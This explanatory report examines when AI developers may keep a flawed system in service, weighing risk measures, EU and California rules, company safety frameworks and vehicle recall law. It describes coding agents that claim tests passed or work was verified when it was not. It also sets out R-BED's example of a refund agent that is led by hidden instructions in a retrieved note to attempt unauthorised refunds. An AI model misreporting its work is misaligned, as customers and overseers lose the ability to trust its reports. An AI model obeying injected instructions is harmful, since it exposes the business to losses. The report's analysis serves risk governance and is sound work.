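# When developers may keep an AI system in service despite a known flaw judged to have little impact

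## What it means to keep a flawed AI system in service

AI systems reach the public with faults, and developers learn more about those faults after release from user complaints, tests published by outside researchers, and their own staff's reviews of sample outputs. When developers find that a system does something harmful or unintended, they can leave it as it is, warn users, patch the fault, restrict who may use the system or for what, roll back to an earlier version, or retire the system. The law requires them to correct some flaws, but much of the choice remains theirs, and they may conclude that the harm is too small to justify doing anything.

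Developers face the same choice before release. Developers of large models publish a system card, which reports a model's tests and known problems at release. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites two such problems. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with a card that lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours seen in coding work, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with a card acknowledging that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents to which it delegates parts of a task, without verifying them.

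Any response to a flaw counts as a remedy, but some remedies achieve much more than others. Safety engineers put a safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for the user last, because people may not follow the information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies this ranking to AI, which makes a warning the weakest remedy a developer can choose. Rollback, which replaces a released version with an earlier one, prevents further damage from the new version but does not undo what that version has already done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep a memory between tasks, treats reverting a stored fact and undoing a payment or a deletion as separate operations. In the vast majority of the systems surveyed, an agent that had taken an irreversible action because of a bad record could not return to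 a known good state.

### Flaws, harm and risk

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected model behaviour that falls outside the purpose and limits the model's makers have documented. The paper uses this broader term because "vulnerability", in computer security, covers only weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, and many reports of bias in AI systems describe no such weakness. The definition depends heavily on documentation, since whoever writes down the intended scope also decides what can count as a flaw. The paper proposes widening that scope when people commonly use a model in ways its developer did not foresee.

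A known flaw is a harmful or unintended behaviour of a released system that its developer has identified. This definition fits less well where the developer expected the behaviour and listed it at release, but that difference hardly matters to the decision to keep the system in service.

How often a flaw occurs is different from how much harm it does. Prevalence is the share of uses in which the flawed behaviour occurs, or the share of users who encounter it. Exposure is the number of uses or people the system reaches in a given period. Severity is how bad the harm is for a person who suffers it. Impact is the harm the flaw causes in the world, which depends on all three and on whether anybody catches the error in time. Materiality is a judgement, made by comparing the impact with a standard, about whether the flaw matters enough to require action or disclosure.

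Safety standards express risk as a combination of a harm's severity and its likelihood. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed model for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, with each possible harm weighted by its probability. Risk in this sense depends on the setting as well as the system, so it can rise even if the model has not changed, for instance when customers begin to use it for more dangerous work. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards and fixes are in place.

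Single errors can also multiply. An error compounds when it feeds into later steps, uses or models and so increases the total harm. Failures are correlated when a system fails in the same way at the same time across many copies or users, as may happen when they all run the same model.

### A coding assistant that reports checks it never ran

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant, a program built on a language model that edits a customer's software, runs commands and reports what it did. In 1 of 2,000 sessions, it reports that it did a check when it did not. For example, it might tell the customer that the tests passed when it never ran them. The company knows this happens. The code may still be good, but the customer doesn't have the evidence that would show it.

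This case is invented, but close counterparts exist. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can build other agents. Four of six unsupported reports on the newly built agents included a claim that code worked or had passed verification when the relevant code had never run in its final form. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. That figure also covers wrong counts, exaggerated success and faulty technical explanations, so it is not directly comparable with the narrow fault in the example, but it suggests that assuming a rate of 1 in 2,000 is not alarmist.

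### Rare, mild and unreported

A company that wants to leave the assistant unchanged might argue that the behaviour is rare, that each instance is mild, or that nobody has reported any harm. People often conflate these claims, but evidence for one gives little support to the others.

Showing that a flaw is rare requires a count of failures over a known number of uses, which complaints cannot supply. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real coding sessions and found that misreported work made up 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer pushed back against the agent. This figure is a share of visible disputes, not a rate per session. Yang and colleagues came closer to a rate by sampling sessions at random and comparing each report with the record of what the agent had done.

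The number of errors a company finds depends on how it looks for them. When Yang and colleagues asked a strong model, GPT-6 Astra, to find unfaithful claims in a report, it found 59.71% of those that human annotators had marked. A detector built around known patterns of misreporting found 86.98%. A company that relied on the first method would miss about four in ten unfaithful claims and think its product was more reliable than it was.

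Showing that instances of a flaw are mild requires tracing their consequences. The findings of Tang and colleagues give the company some support. In 90.50% of their episodes the harm was limited to effort or lost trust, another 8.44% damaged a system in a way that was easy to reverse, and only 11 of 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to undo. But their automated labelling was least reliable on severity, where it agreed with the expert labels 64% of the time. In 91.49% of the episodes whose outcome appeared in the logs, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer using it objected. Tang and colleagues warn that the low damage does not show the agents are safe, because developers were absorbing the errors before they could spread.

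The errors that people do catch also vary in how long they take to deal with. Yang and colleagues measured the time agents spent responding and running tools after a user challenged a false report. The median was 5.57 minutes and the mean 12.71, and the worst tenth of cases took over half an hour. These figures exclude the user's own time between messages and the false reports that nobody challenged, which may do more harm. In Smyth and colleagues' file-review tests, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A customer who trusts such a report goes without a check and probably gets worse work too.

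A lack of reported harm is good evidence that a flaw has little impact only if people who suffer harm would notice it, trace it to the assistant, know where to complain and take the trouble to do so. In the coding example, a customer who believes that the tests ran has no reason to look again, and if the software breaks a month later they may well blame their own code. Tang and colleagues could not see problems that developers had quietly fixed themselves, because these leave no trace in a conversation. Public collections of AI incidents do not fill this gap because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, they depend on voluntary reports. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* described harm reporting in 2024 as largely ad hoc. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for a reporting system, notes that coordination is especially difficult when one flaw affects several AI systems at once.

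The company could test how well its complaints channel detects harm by searching its logs for false reports, contacting the customers who received them, and counting how many suffered a loss and how many of those had complained. Until it does something like this, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the flaw has little impact.

### Compared with what?

Anyone who calls a flaw minor is comparing the system with a baseline, such as no system, the previous model, a competitor's model or a human doing the task. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) distinguish absolute risk (the total) from marginal risk (the difference from a baseline). They consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure and an easier one to obtain.

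The choice of baseline can reverse the judgment about a flaw. Compared with having no assistant, every false report is one the product has introduced. But if the previous version skipped checks more often, the present one is an improvement and a rollback would do harm. Programmers also skip tests and say they ran them, so a comparison with human work depends on how often they do this, which the company may be unable to find out. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that an AI system often replaces a process whose error rate is unknown and which people consider safe by convention.

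The relevant comparison for a flawed system is with whatever customers would use under the remedy being considered. For a rollback, that is the previous version. For retirement, it is whatever customers would turn to instead, and for a patch, it is the patched system, including anything the patch breaks. The company can use these comparisons to choose the better option, but it needs an absolute figure to judge whether the harm under the best option is tolerable.

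*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute rather than relative terms, because a 5% rise in deaths is far worse for heart attacks than for shark attacks. It leaves open whether a baseline that includes current AI systems should count the company's own systems or only those of its competitors.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two baselines for measuring a new model's risk, a world without modern AI and one that already includes the riskiest available models. The second baseline moves as riskier models are released, so each new model can look only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total risk climbs to an unacceptable level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to using existing models as a baseline for much the same reason.

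Pointing to competitors with the same flaw is a particularly poor excuse when the flaw causes accidents. A criminal who can already get help from one unsafe model may gain little from a second, though only under conditions that Williams and colleagues doubt. But harm from ordinary malfunction grows with the number of people exposed. If a rival's assistant also invents test results, that harms the rival's customers without making the company's own customers any better off.

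### What the company would need to know

Before leaving the coding assistant in service, the company would need answers to at least these questions:

- How did it arrive at 1 in 2,000? The figure means little without the sampling method and the share of false reports that the detector misses.
- Which checks does the assistant skip, and in whose work? An average can hide a cluster of failures in long sessions, or in software that handles payments.
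- What do customers do after reading the report? Some will rerun the tests as a matter of habit. Others hand over more of the work: among the episodes that damaged a system in Tang and colleagues' data, 7.82% of those from command-line tools reached something outside the project, against 1.60% of those from code editors.
- Does anything else rely on the report? Agents that resume a long task often work from the record an earlier session left, so a false entry can compound.
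- Do the failures strike independently, or could one common trigger make the assistant skip the same check for thousands of customers in the same week?
- What would each remedy cost, what new faults might it bring, and what would customers use in the meantime?

### Two positions

One view is that developers may keep a system with some known flaws in service because every system has flaws, and a developer that withdrew its product over each one would have nothing left to offer. Cattell and colleagues observe that people expect machine-learning models to make mistakes. In their example of a spam filter, a report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may not call for a change, but an easy way to get past the filter deserves attention. Withdrawal also harms users, who lose a tool they depend on and may replace it with a worse one. Returning to an older version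 is not necessarily safer. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, although misreporting grew as a share of them and changes in how people used the tools make the trend harder to interpret. Cattell and colleagues do accept that some incidents are unacceptable even if they happen only once.

The opposing view is mainly about who decides. A company that earns money from a system has a reason to judge its flaws minor, and this can sway even an honest company. Williams and colleagues warn that bias can lead companies to overrate their own safety measures, and that competition may make this worse. The published standards don't offer much of a check either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every provider below 25% on defining the risk it will tolerate in terms that outsiders can verify. Hiring an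 assessor does not necessarily help. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early audits called "external", the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and set its scope. Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to settle disputes over flaws.

Outside judges make mistakes too. A report can look damning without revealing a real fault, as Cattell and colleagues acknowledge, while a vendor can dismiss a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody else can check. One can accept that some flawed systems should stay in service and still deny that the vendor alone should choose which. These positions conflict when the evidence is thin and someone has to get the benefit of the doubt. The coding assistant's vendor holds the session logs behind the figure of 1 in 2,000. An outsider without access to them can argue that this rate is too high, but can't check whether the figure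 is correct.

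## What laws, company policies and proposed frameworks require

Rules written for AI focus on sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, and on catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. They mostly don't cover the hypothetical coding assistant, which falsely reports having run a check in 1 of 2,000 sessions. Contract and consumer law still apply to its vendor, but the AI-specific rules leave the vendor wide discretion.

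### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products, and systems for listed fields such as education, employment, credit and policing. Article 9 applies to the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and then give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it set beforehand.

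The EU AI Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so a provider may keep a high-risk system on the market with a known flaw. But the provider can't rely on a warning if it could feasibly have removed the flaw through better design.

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. This duty applies even if the breach has little impact. For example, providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, so a flaw that pushes accuracy below the stated level may call for correction even if nobody has come to harm.

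National market surveillance authorities can overrule the provider's judgement. Under Article 79, an AI system presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose and foreseeable use. An authority that investigates such a system and finds a breach can order it corrected, withdrawn or recalled. Under Article 82, an authority that finds a high-risk system compliant but still dangerous must require the company to remove the danger.

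Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents under Article 73. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, and less time for deaths and infrastructure failures. Because the definition is based on the outcome of an incident, a flaw that causes thousands of small losses may never trigger a report.

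Many of these duties have not yet begun. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main high-risk obligations. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for systems in the listed fields and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The change took effect on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Articles 9 and 20 follow the postponed dates. Articles 73, 79 and 82 are in a different chapter, which applied from 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. However, Articles 73 and 82 cover only high-risk systems, so they will probably matter little until the high-risk rules start.

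Article 111 of the Act, as first adopted, applies the high-risk duties to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A company that leaves an old system unchanged, flaws included, may therefore avoid duties that a significant redesign would trigger.

A coding assistant is not high-risk under the EU AI Act merely because it writes software. Article 79 of the Act applies to AI systems generally, but it concerns risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Wasted hours and lost money are not in themselves harms of that kind.

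### The Code of Practice and California's SB 53

Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing that risk.

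According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code requires signatories to compare each systemic risk with acceptance criteria that include a safety margin. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. Signatories must also give their reasons for going ahead with a release. If the risk is still unacceptable with safeguards in place, Ziosi and colleagues say the developer should add more until it is acceptable, halt deployment, or recall a model it has already released.

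The code comes close to what one would want for a known flaw, since it requires the developer to set a standard, leave a margin for error, and act if the system fails. But these duties cover only systemic risk, so a developer could follow the code and have no duty under it to assess how often its model invents test results.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident involving certain dangerous conduct by a model could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition excludes much of the harm that builds up over many incidents. For example, a flaw that cost a million customers $2,000 each would do $2 billion of damage, but the losses would probably count as separate incidents.

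Under SB 53, developers can also be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which adds that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Violations are harder to prove when a framework is vague.

### What the company frameworks cover

Several developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. This threshold is far higher than California's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

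The coding assistant's false reports would fail at least the severity and novelty tests. They also fall outside OpenAI's thresholds, which concern what a model can do rather than what it does badly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* places GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A model could constantly misreport its work without approaching that level.

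OpenAI makes these decisions itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. According to the post, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The policy is weaker for released systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that OpenAI commits to halting development at critical thresholds but does not address taking a model out of service.

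AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This could lower the standard for a decision about a dangerous capability, but it does not excuse an ordinary malfunction, which the framework does not cover.

OpenAI's published framework dates from April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version.

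Legal duties can make a developer address risks that its voluntary policy leaves out. OpenAI's voluntary policy excludes persuasion because it doesn't fit the company's definition of severe harm, a choice thezvi criticises in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which is closely related to persuasion.

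Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3 in February 2026. Version 2.2, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed, set capability levels that triggered stricter safeguards. It committed Anthropic to pause training of more capable models if safeguards fell short, and mentioned removing a model from service as a last resort. It also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had released equally dangerous capabilities without them, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that version 3 dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans and risk reports.

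In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", the points at which it thinks a model carries a heightened risk of severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises the framework for not defining "heightened" or "severe", and for setting no acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind leaves approval to internal governance bodies and scored only 12% on risk governance. In the framework's February 2025 edition, DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures.

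All three companies' policies focus on severe harm. A developer may track everyday faults through product testing or customer support, but customers cannot learn from its published framework how many false test reports the developer will tolerate.

### How the frameworks compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, treat them, and govern the process, with equal weight for each area. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. One researcher scored risk governance, another scored the remaining areas, and two more then checked the scores for consistency.

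Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from lacking measures that at least one competitor has already adopted.

These scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a brief policy could score lower than a careless one that promises a lot. The assessment was also not fully independent, because SaferAI, which produced it, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

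A high total score is a poor guide to how well a developer handles a common flaw of moderate severity, and the scores on individual criteria are more informative about known flaws. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less on monitoring released systems for new risks, which is how a developer would find a flaw that its tests had missed. Cohere came last overall but scored highest for ranking risks by likelihood and severity, which a company needs to do for a common flaw of moderate severity.

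Ziosi and colleagues explain why the companies' standards are hard to compare. Other safety-critical industries often state how much harm they will accept. The UK's nuclear regulator, for instance, treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators commonly have to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under the same rule, a known AI flaw in this middle range would need fixing if the fix was cheap enough, even if the harm was small.

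AI developers tend to use capability thresholds as a substitute for measuring risk. Some stop release or development when a model reaches a threshold, while others add further safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues write that companies often leave out the safety margin that the EU code requires. Companies also choose different baselines. Two developers could therefore find the same problem and both call the risk acceptable, but mean different things by "acceptable".

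Developers also tend to judge risks one at a time. Ziosi and colleagues found no settled method for combining them. A company could use a weighted sum, but someone would have to decide how much a privacy violation counts relative to a financial loss. Other industries sometimes accept a new risk if they reduce another by at least as much. It is unclear whether AI developers could do this fairly, or whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to keep a system off the market. Flaws raise the same problem, because twenty that look minor separately could together make a product unreliable.

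### R-BED and the refund agent

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), short for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, proposes a more direct way to use test results to decide whether a system should operate. It assesses a configured system, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, data and safeguards, because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

The method separates failure from harm. For one kind of failure, the expected loss from a single use is

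E[L] = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | F, H].

P(F) is the probability of the failure, P(H | F) is the probability that a failure causes harm despite the safeguards, and E[S | F, H] is the average severity of that harm. For the coding assistant, the figure of 1 in 2,000 gives only P(F). The vendor would still need to measure how often a false report leads to damage and how severe that damage is. Srivastava also requires a separate review of severe but plausible scenarios, since a low average does not rule out a rare disaster.

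A company using R-BED starts by describing the system and where it will operate. It writes down claims that tests could prove wrong, lists the possible harms, and sets limits before testing. After the tests it gives each claim one of four statuses:

- Supported, but only for the tested system, conditions and period
- Refuted
- Unresolved, because the evidence is too weak
- Not applicable, with a reason

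A named person or body then decides whether to deploy the system, restrict it, refer the decision to someone with more authority, fix the problem, or stop.

Srivastava sets eight rules for deploying or restricting a system. Every approval must expire. A company can't fully deploy a system if the evidence refutes an important claim, or if a claim connected to a high-consequence harm remains unresolved. A harm is high-consequence if it is severe or irreversible, and the company can't downgrade it by pointing to a safeguard. Safeguards count only if there is evidence that they work. The company must state an upper limit for the remaining risk or admit that it can't estimate the risk.

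Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The agent might retrieve a note containing hidden instructions and follow them instead of the refund policy. In the first round of tests, 3 of 20 such notes made the agent attempt a refund above its limit. This refuted the claim that a note could not override the policy.

The company also claimed that a check on its server would block these refunds. None of 25 forced attempts went through, but the test was so small that the upper bound on the failure rate was 13.7%, above the company's limit of 10%. The claim therefore remained unresolved, and the company restricted the agent to a test environment with no access to real payments.

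The company then added an independent authorisation service, and a reviewer outside the development team tested it. Malicious notes still prompted the agent to attempt refunds, but none of 60 forced attempts succeeded. This lowered the upper bound on the success rate to 6%, which was enough to support the claim. A separate test found no leaks between customer accounts in 60 attempts.

Even so, the agent did not qualify for full release. The company had banned all unauthorised refunds but had no evidence that the ban held in conditions close to real use. It approved a pilot covering 5% of support tickets for 30 days, with humans still approving refunds. Srivastava stresses that the 5% cap only limits the scale of harm. The authorisation service and a control on access to account data have to prevent the harm.

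The limits in this example are loose. A 6% chance that a forced attack succeeds would be far too high for most payment systems, and Srivastava accepts that a general release would need a much stricter standard. Nobody has shown that R-BED leads to better decisions, and Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test.

Under R-BED, whether the coding assistant could be fully deployed would depend on what the vendor claimed. If the vendor claimed that the assistant never reports a check it did not run, a single false report would refute the claim and rule out full deployment. The vendor could instead claim, before testing, that false reports occur in no more than 1 in 1,000 sessions. Five false reports in 10,000 sessions would match the expected rate of 1 in 2,000, but the 95% upper bound would be about 1.05 in 1,000, so the claim would stay unresolved. Ten in 20,000 sessions would lower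 the bound to about 0.85 in 1,000 and support the claim.

The flaw could remain even if a test found no failures. Srivastava calculates that a company needs 2,995 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. An assistant that fails once in 2,000 sessions would complete 2,995 sessions without a failure about 22% of the time.

The vendor might therefore justify keeping the assistant in service for ordinary projects. This would be harder to justify for software that handles payments, because an untested change could cause severe or irreversible losses. If the evidence did not settle a claim about those losses, the vendor could continue only under restrictions, with a safeguard outside the model that prevented the harm. A separate program could compare each report with the record of commands and block any claim that a test ran when it had not.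 Customer review would count as a safeguard only if tests with planted errors showed that customers caught the errors.

R-BED still lets the company write the claims and set the limits. The approver must be independent of the product's business owner for high-consequence harms, but the company could choose a lenient standard for everything else.

### A tolerance for wrong answers

Shelby considers businesses that depend on AI. Financial regulators in the UK require firms to identify important services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption the firm can allow before the harm becomes intolerable. Firms must show that they can stay within this limit during severe but plausible disruptions. Shelby argues that these rules already cover AI systems that important services rely on, so banks can't wait for the AI Act's postponed duties.

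Firms usually express an impact tolerance as a length of time, which works for a system that stops but works badly for AI, which may keep responding while its answers get worse. Shelby gives the example of a credit model that becomes less accurate as a lender moves into a new group of customers. Every application still gets a quick decision, so the lender records no outage, but more and more of the decisions are wrong.

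Shelby's proposal has five steps. First, the firm maps the AI systems behind each important service and classifies each system by how much the service depends on it and how easily the firm could replace it or work without it. Second, the firm sets a tolerance for correctness as well as downtime, including the point at which it will treat a worsening system as failed. Third, it monitors changes in the data and checks the system's answers against cases with known results to detect when the system reaches that point. Fourth, it prepares and rehearses a fallback. Fifth, it examines how much it depends on each AI provider across all its services.

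The fallback has to work in practice. A bank that replaces its customer-service staff with a chatbot can't count on those staff to take over if it has dismissed them or let their skills decline. Shelby applies the same reasoning to a model that monitors transactions. A bank that has scrapped its older rules-based system has no fallback and faces the highest level of concern, while one that keeps a working alternative can tolerate more problems with the AI.

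Under Shelby's method, the coding assistant's classification would depend on the customer. A team that uses it to build minor internal tools and could easily switch to another product would need ordinary monitoring. A bank that uses it to change payment software would have a critical dependency. The bank would have a fallback to rehearse if its own engineers still ran the tests independently, but if it had come to rely on the assistant's reports, it might discover that nobody was checking the code.

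To set a tolerance, the bank would decide how many untested changes could reach the payment service before it stopped accepting the assistant's reports. One false report in 2,000 sessions might be acceptable if another test caught nearly every resulting error, but it might be too many if each one sent untested code straight into use. Shelby gives no method for choosing the number, so a firm could still set a high limit to avoid expensive changes.

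Monitoring is also harder for a customer than for the vendor. Shelby acknowledges that firms may struggle to detect declining performance in AI they access through an outside provider, especially if the provider changes the model without notice. The bank can rerun its own tests and compare the results with the assistant's reports, but it can't see whether the same fault is spreading among the vendor's other customers.

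## How vehicle, aviation, medical-device and accounting rules judge small defects

Carmakers, aircraft manufacturers, medical-device companies and listed companies also find faults in what they have already released, and their regulators have had decades to work out which faults can remain. The regulators differ on how much a fault's rarity should matter. Under US vehicle law, rarity matters little once a company has admitted a safety defect. Aviation and medical-device regulators estimate probabilities. Accounting regulators accept a small percentage threshold as a starting point for judging an error, but other facts can override it.

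### Vehicles: the inconsequentiality test

A US vehicle maker that finds a safety defect, or a breach of a federal safety standard (a "noncompliance"), must notify owners and fix the problem for free. It is exempt from both duties if it petitions the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and persuades the agency that the problem is "inconsequential to motor vehicle safety". NHTSA must publish notice of the petition and let anyone comment before it decides.

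Congress did not define "inconsequential". In *General Motors LLC, Denial of Consolidated Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Defect* (Federal Register, 2020), NHTSA gave the word its dictionary meaning: unimportant, or able to be ignored. The maker must prove that the problem is inconsequential, which is especially hard for a defect. A maker must recall a defective vehicle only after it or NHTSA has decided that the defect poses an unreasonable risk, so a maker that files a petition is asking NHTSA to agree that an unreasonable risk is unimportant.

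Before the GM case, NHTSA knew of only three petitions about defects. It had granted one, for a Suzuki motorcycle whose label gave a total weight rating of 60 pounds. The motorcycle could still carry its proper load, and riders could see the mistake because the label gave axle ratings of 330 and 540 pounds just below. Petitions about noncompliance succeed more often when they concern labels, for example where a misspelt word or the wrong type size would not mislead anyone. They rarely succeed when a part performs worse than the standard requires.

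Makers often argue that a problem affects few vehicles, that few of those vehicles will fail, or that nobody has been hurt. NHTSA gives these arguments little weight. A low failure rate means fewer people get hurt, but NHTSA mainly considers how much danger a person in the car is in when the part fails. It rejected a petition from National Coach about buses that could overload their rear axles when full, even though the company argued that most of the buses never ran full and that nobody had complained. It also rejected one from Fiat about corroding undercarriages, because it could infer from the part involved that a crash was possible.

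The absence of serious injuries so far may also be luck. NHTSA quotes a 1977 appeals court ruling that avoiding serious injury in the past does "not mean that good luck will continue to work".

Injuries and near misses can also go unreported. NHTSA (2026) made this point in June when it denied Harbor Freight Tools' petition over about 3,832 trailer lights. In lab tests, two of six lights of one type were too dim, and three of eleven of another type were too bright, the worst by 38%. The company said the differences were too small for other drivers to notice and that it had received no complaints. NHTSA replied that a driver dazzled at night by a passing trailer could hardly identify the brand of its lights, so complaints were extremely unlikely whether or not the lights were dangerous.

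The hypothetical coding assistant has a similar problem, because customers who believe a false report see no reason to complain. Under NHTSA's approach, the low rate of false reports and the lack of complaints would do little to support the vendor's case. The vendor would have to show that a customer who receives a false report is not much worse off than one who receives a true report. It might be able to show this for a hobby project with its own automatic tests, but probably not for payment software that is released in reliance on the report.

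The comparison has limits because vehicle law protects people from crashes, injury and death, which most bad code does not cause. Taken literally, a rule that ignores frequency would also force companies to fix faults that almost nobody will encounter. Vehicle law partly avoids this because the maker or NHTSA can consider likelihood earlier, when deciding whether the risk is unreasonable.

### General Motors and the Takata airbags

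The GM case tested how much evidence a company would need to show that a dangerous defect will almost never cause harm. Takata made airbag inflators whose propellant breaks down after years of heat and humidity, so they can explode in a crash and spray metal fragments at the people in the car. By November 2020, these explosions had killed 18 people in the US and injured hundreds. Takata declared the inflators defective, which obliged the carmakers that used them to recall their vehicles.

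GM asked NHTSA to exempt about 5.9 million pickup trucks and sport utility vehicles from model years 2007 to 2014. It argued that its inflators had a safer design and that its vehicles had cooler cabins, and it backed this up with a large amount of evidence:

- Takata had fired more than 4,200 inflators taken from GM's vehicles, and none had ruptured.
- GM estimated that 66,894 of the airbags had deployed in real crashes without a reported rupture.
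- A contractor had artificially aged new inflators to simulate 35 years of use, and none of GM's inflators had ruptured.
- A computer model based on this work put the risk at zero for the first 30 years in vehicles with cool cabins, the group to which GM said all of its vehicles belonged.

NHTSA knew of no rupture in any of these vehicles but denied the petition. Four inflators from GM's vehicles had produced abnormally high pressure when fired, and one had nearly ruptured. A nearly identical inflator used by another carmaker had ruptured once in 6,771 tests. If GM's inflators had the same failure rate, 4,200 tests would have about a 54% chance of producing no ruptures.

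The computer model also simulated too few deployments to reliably detect a rare defect. It ran 32,000, and NHTSA pointed out that it would probably show no risk if the true rupture rate was 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing no rupture in 32,000 deployments is about 73%. The model also relied on the ageing study, which had not reproduced the pores and cracks that form in old propellant.

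GM's crash record mixed new airbags with old ones. In the hottest and most humid states, ruptures generally begin after more than ten years of use, so thousands of safe deployments in newer vehicles are little evidence that the same airbags will be safe later. Some of GM's estimates also combined results from hot and cool regions, which understated the risk in the hot ones.

NHTSA also objected that GM had estimated the risk of each deployment but not the risk across the whole fleet. Even if any one airbag is very unlikely to rupture, the chance that at least one will is much higher when thousands deploy over the coming years.

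NHTSA rejected GM's argument that its inflators were safer than other Takata inflators, because being safer than another defective product does not make a defect inconsequential. AI developers make a similar argument when they compare a flaw with a competitor's. GM also warned that dealers might make mistakes while replacing the airbags. NHTSA said this had no bearing on whether the defect was inconsequential and that GM had offered no evidence for it. Leaving out the risks of a repair is sensible when judging whether a flaw matters, but a company choosing between remedies needs to know what harm each one might do.

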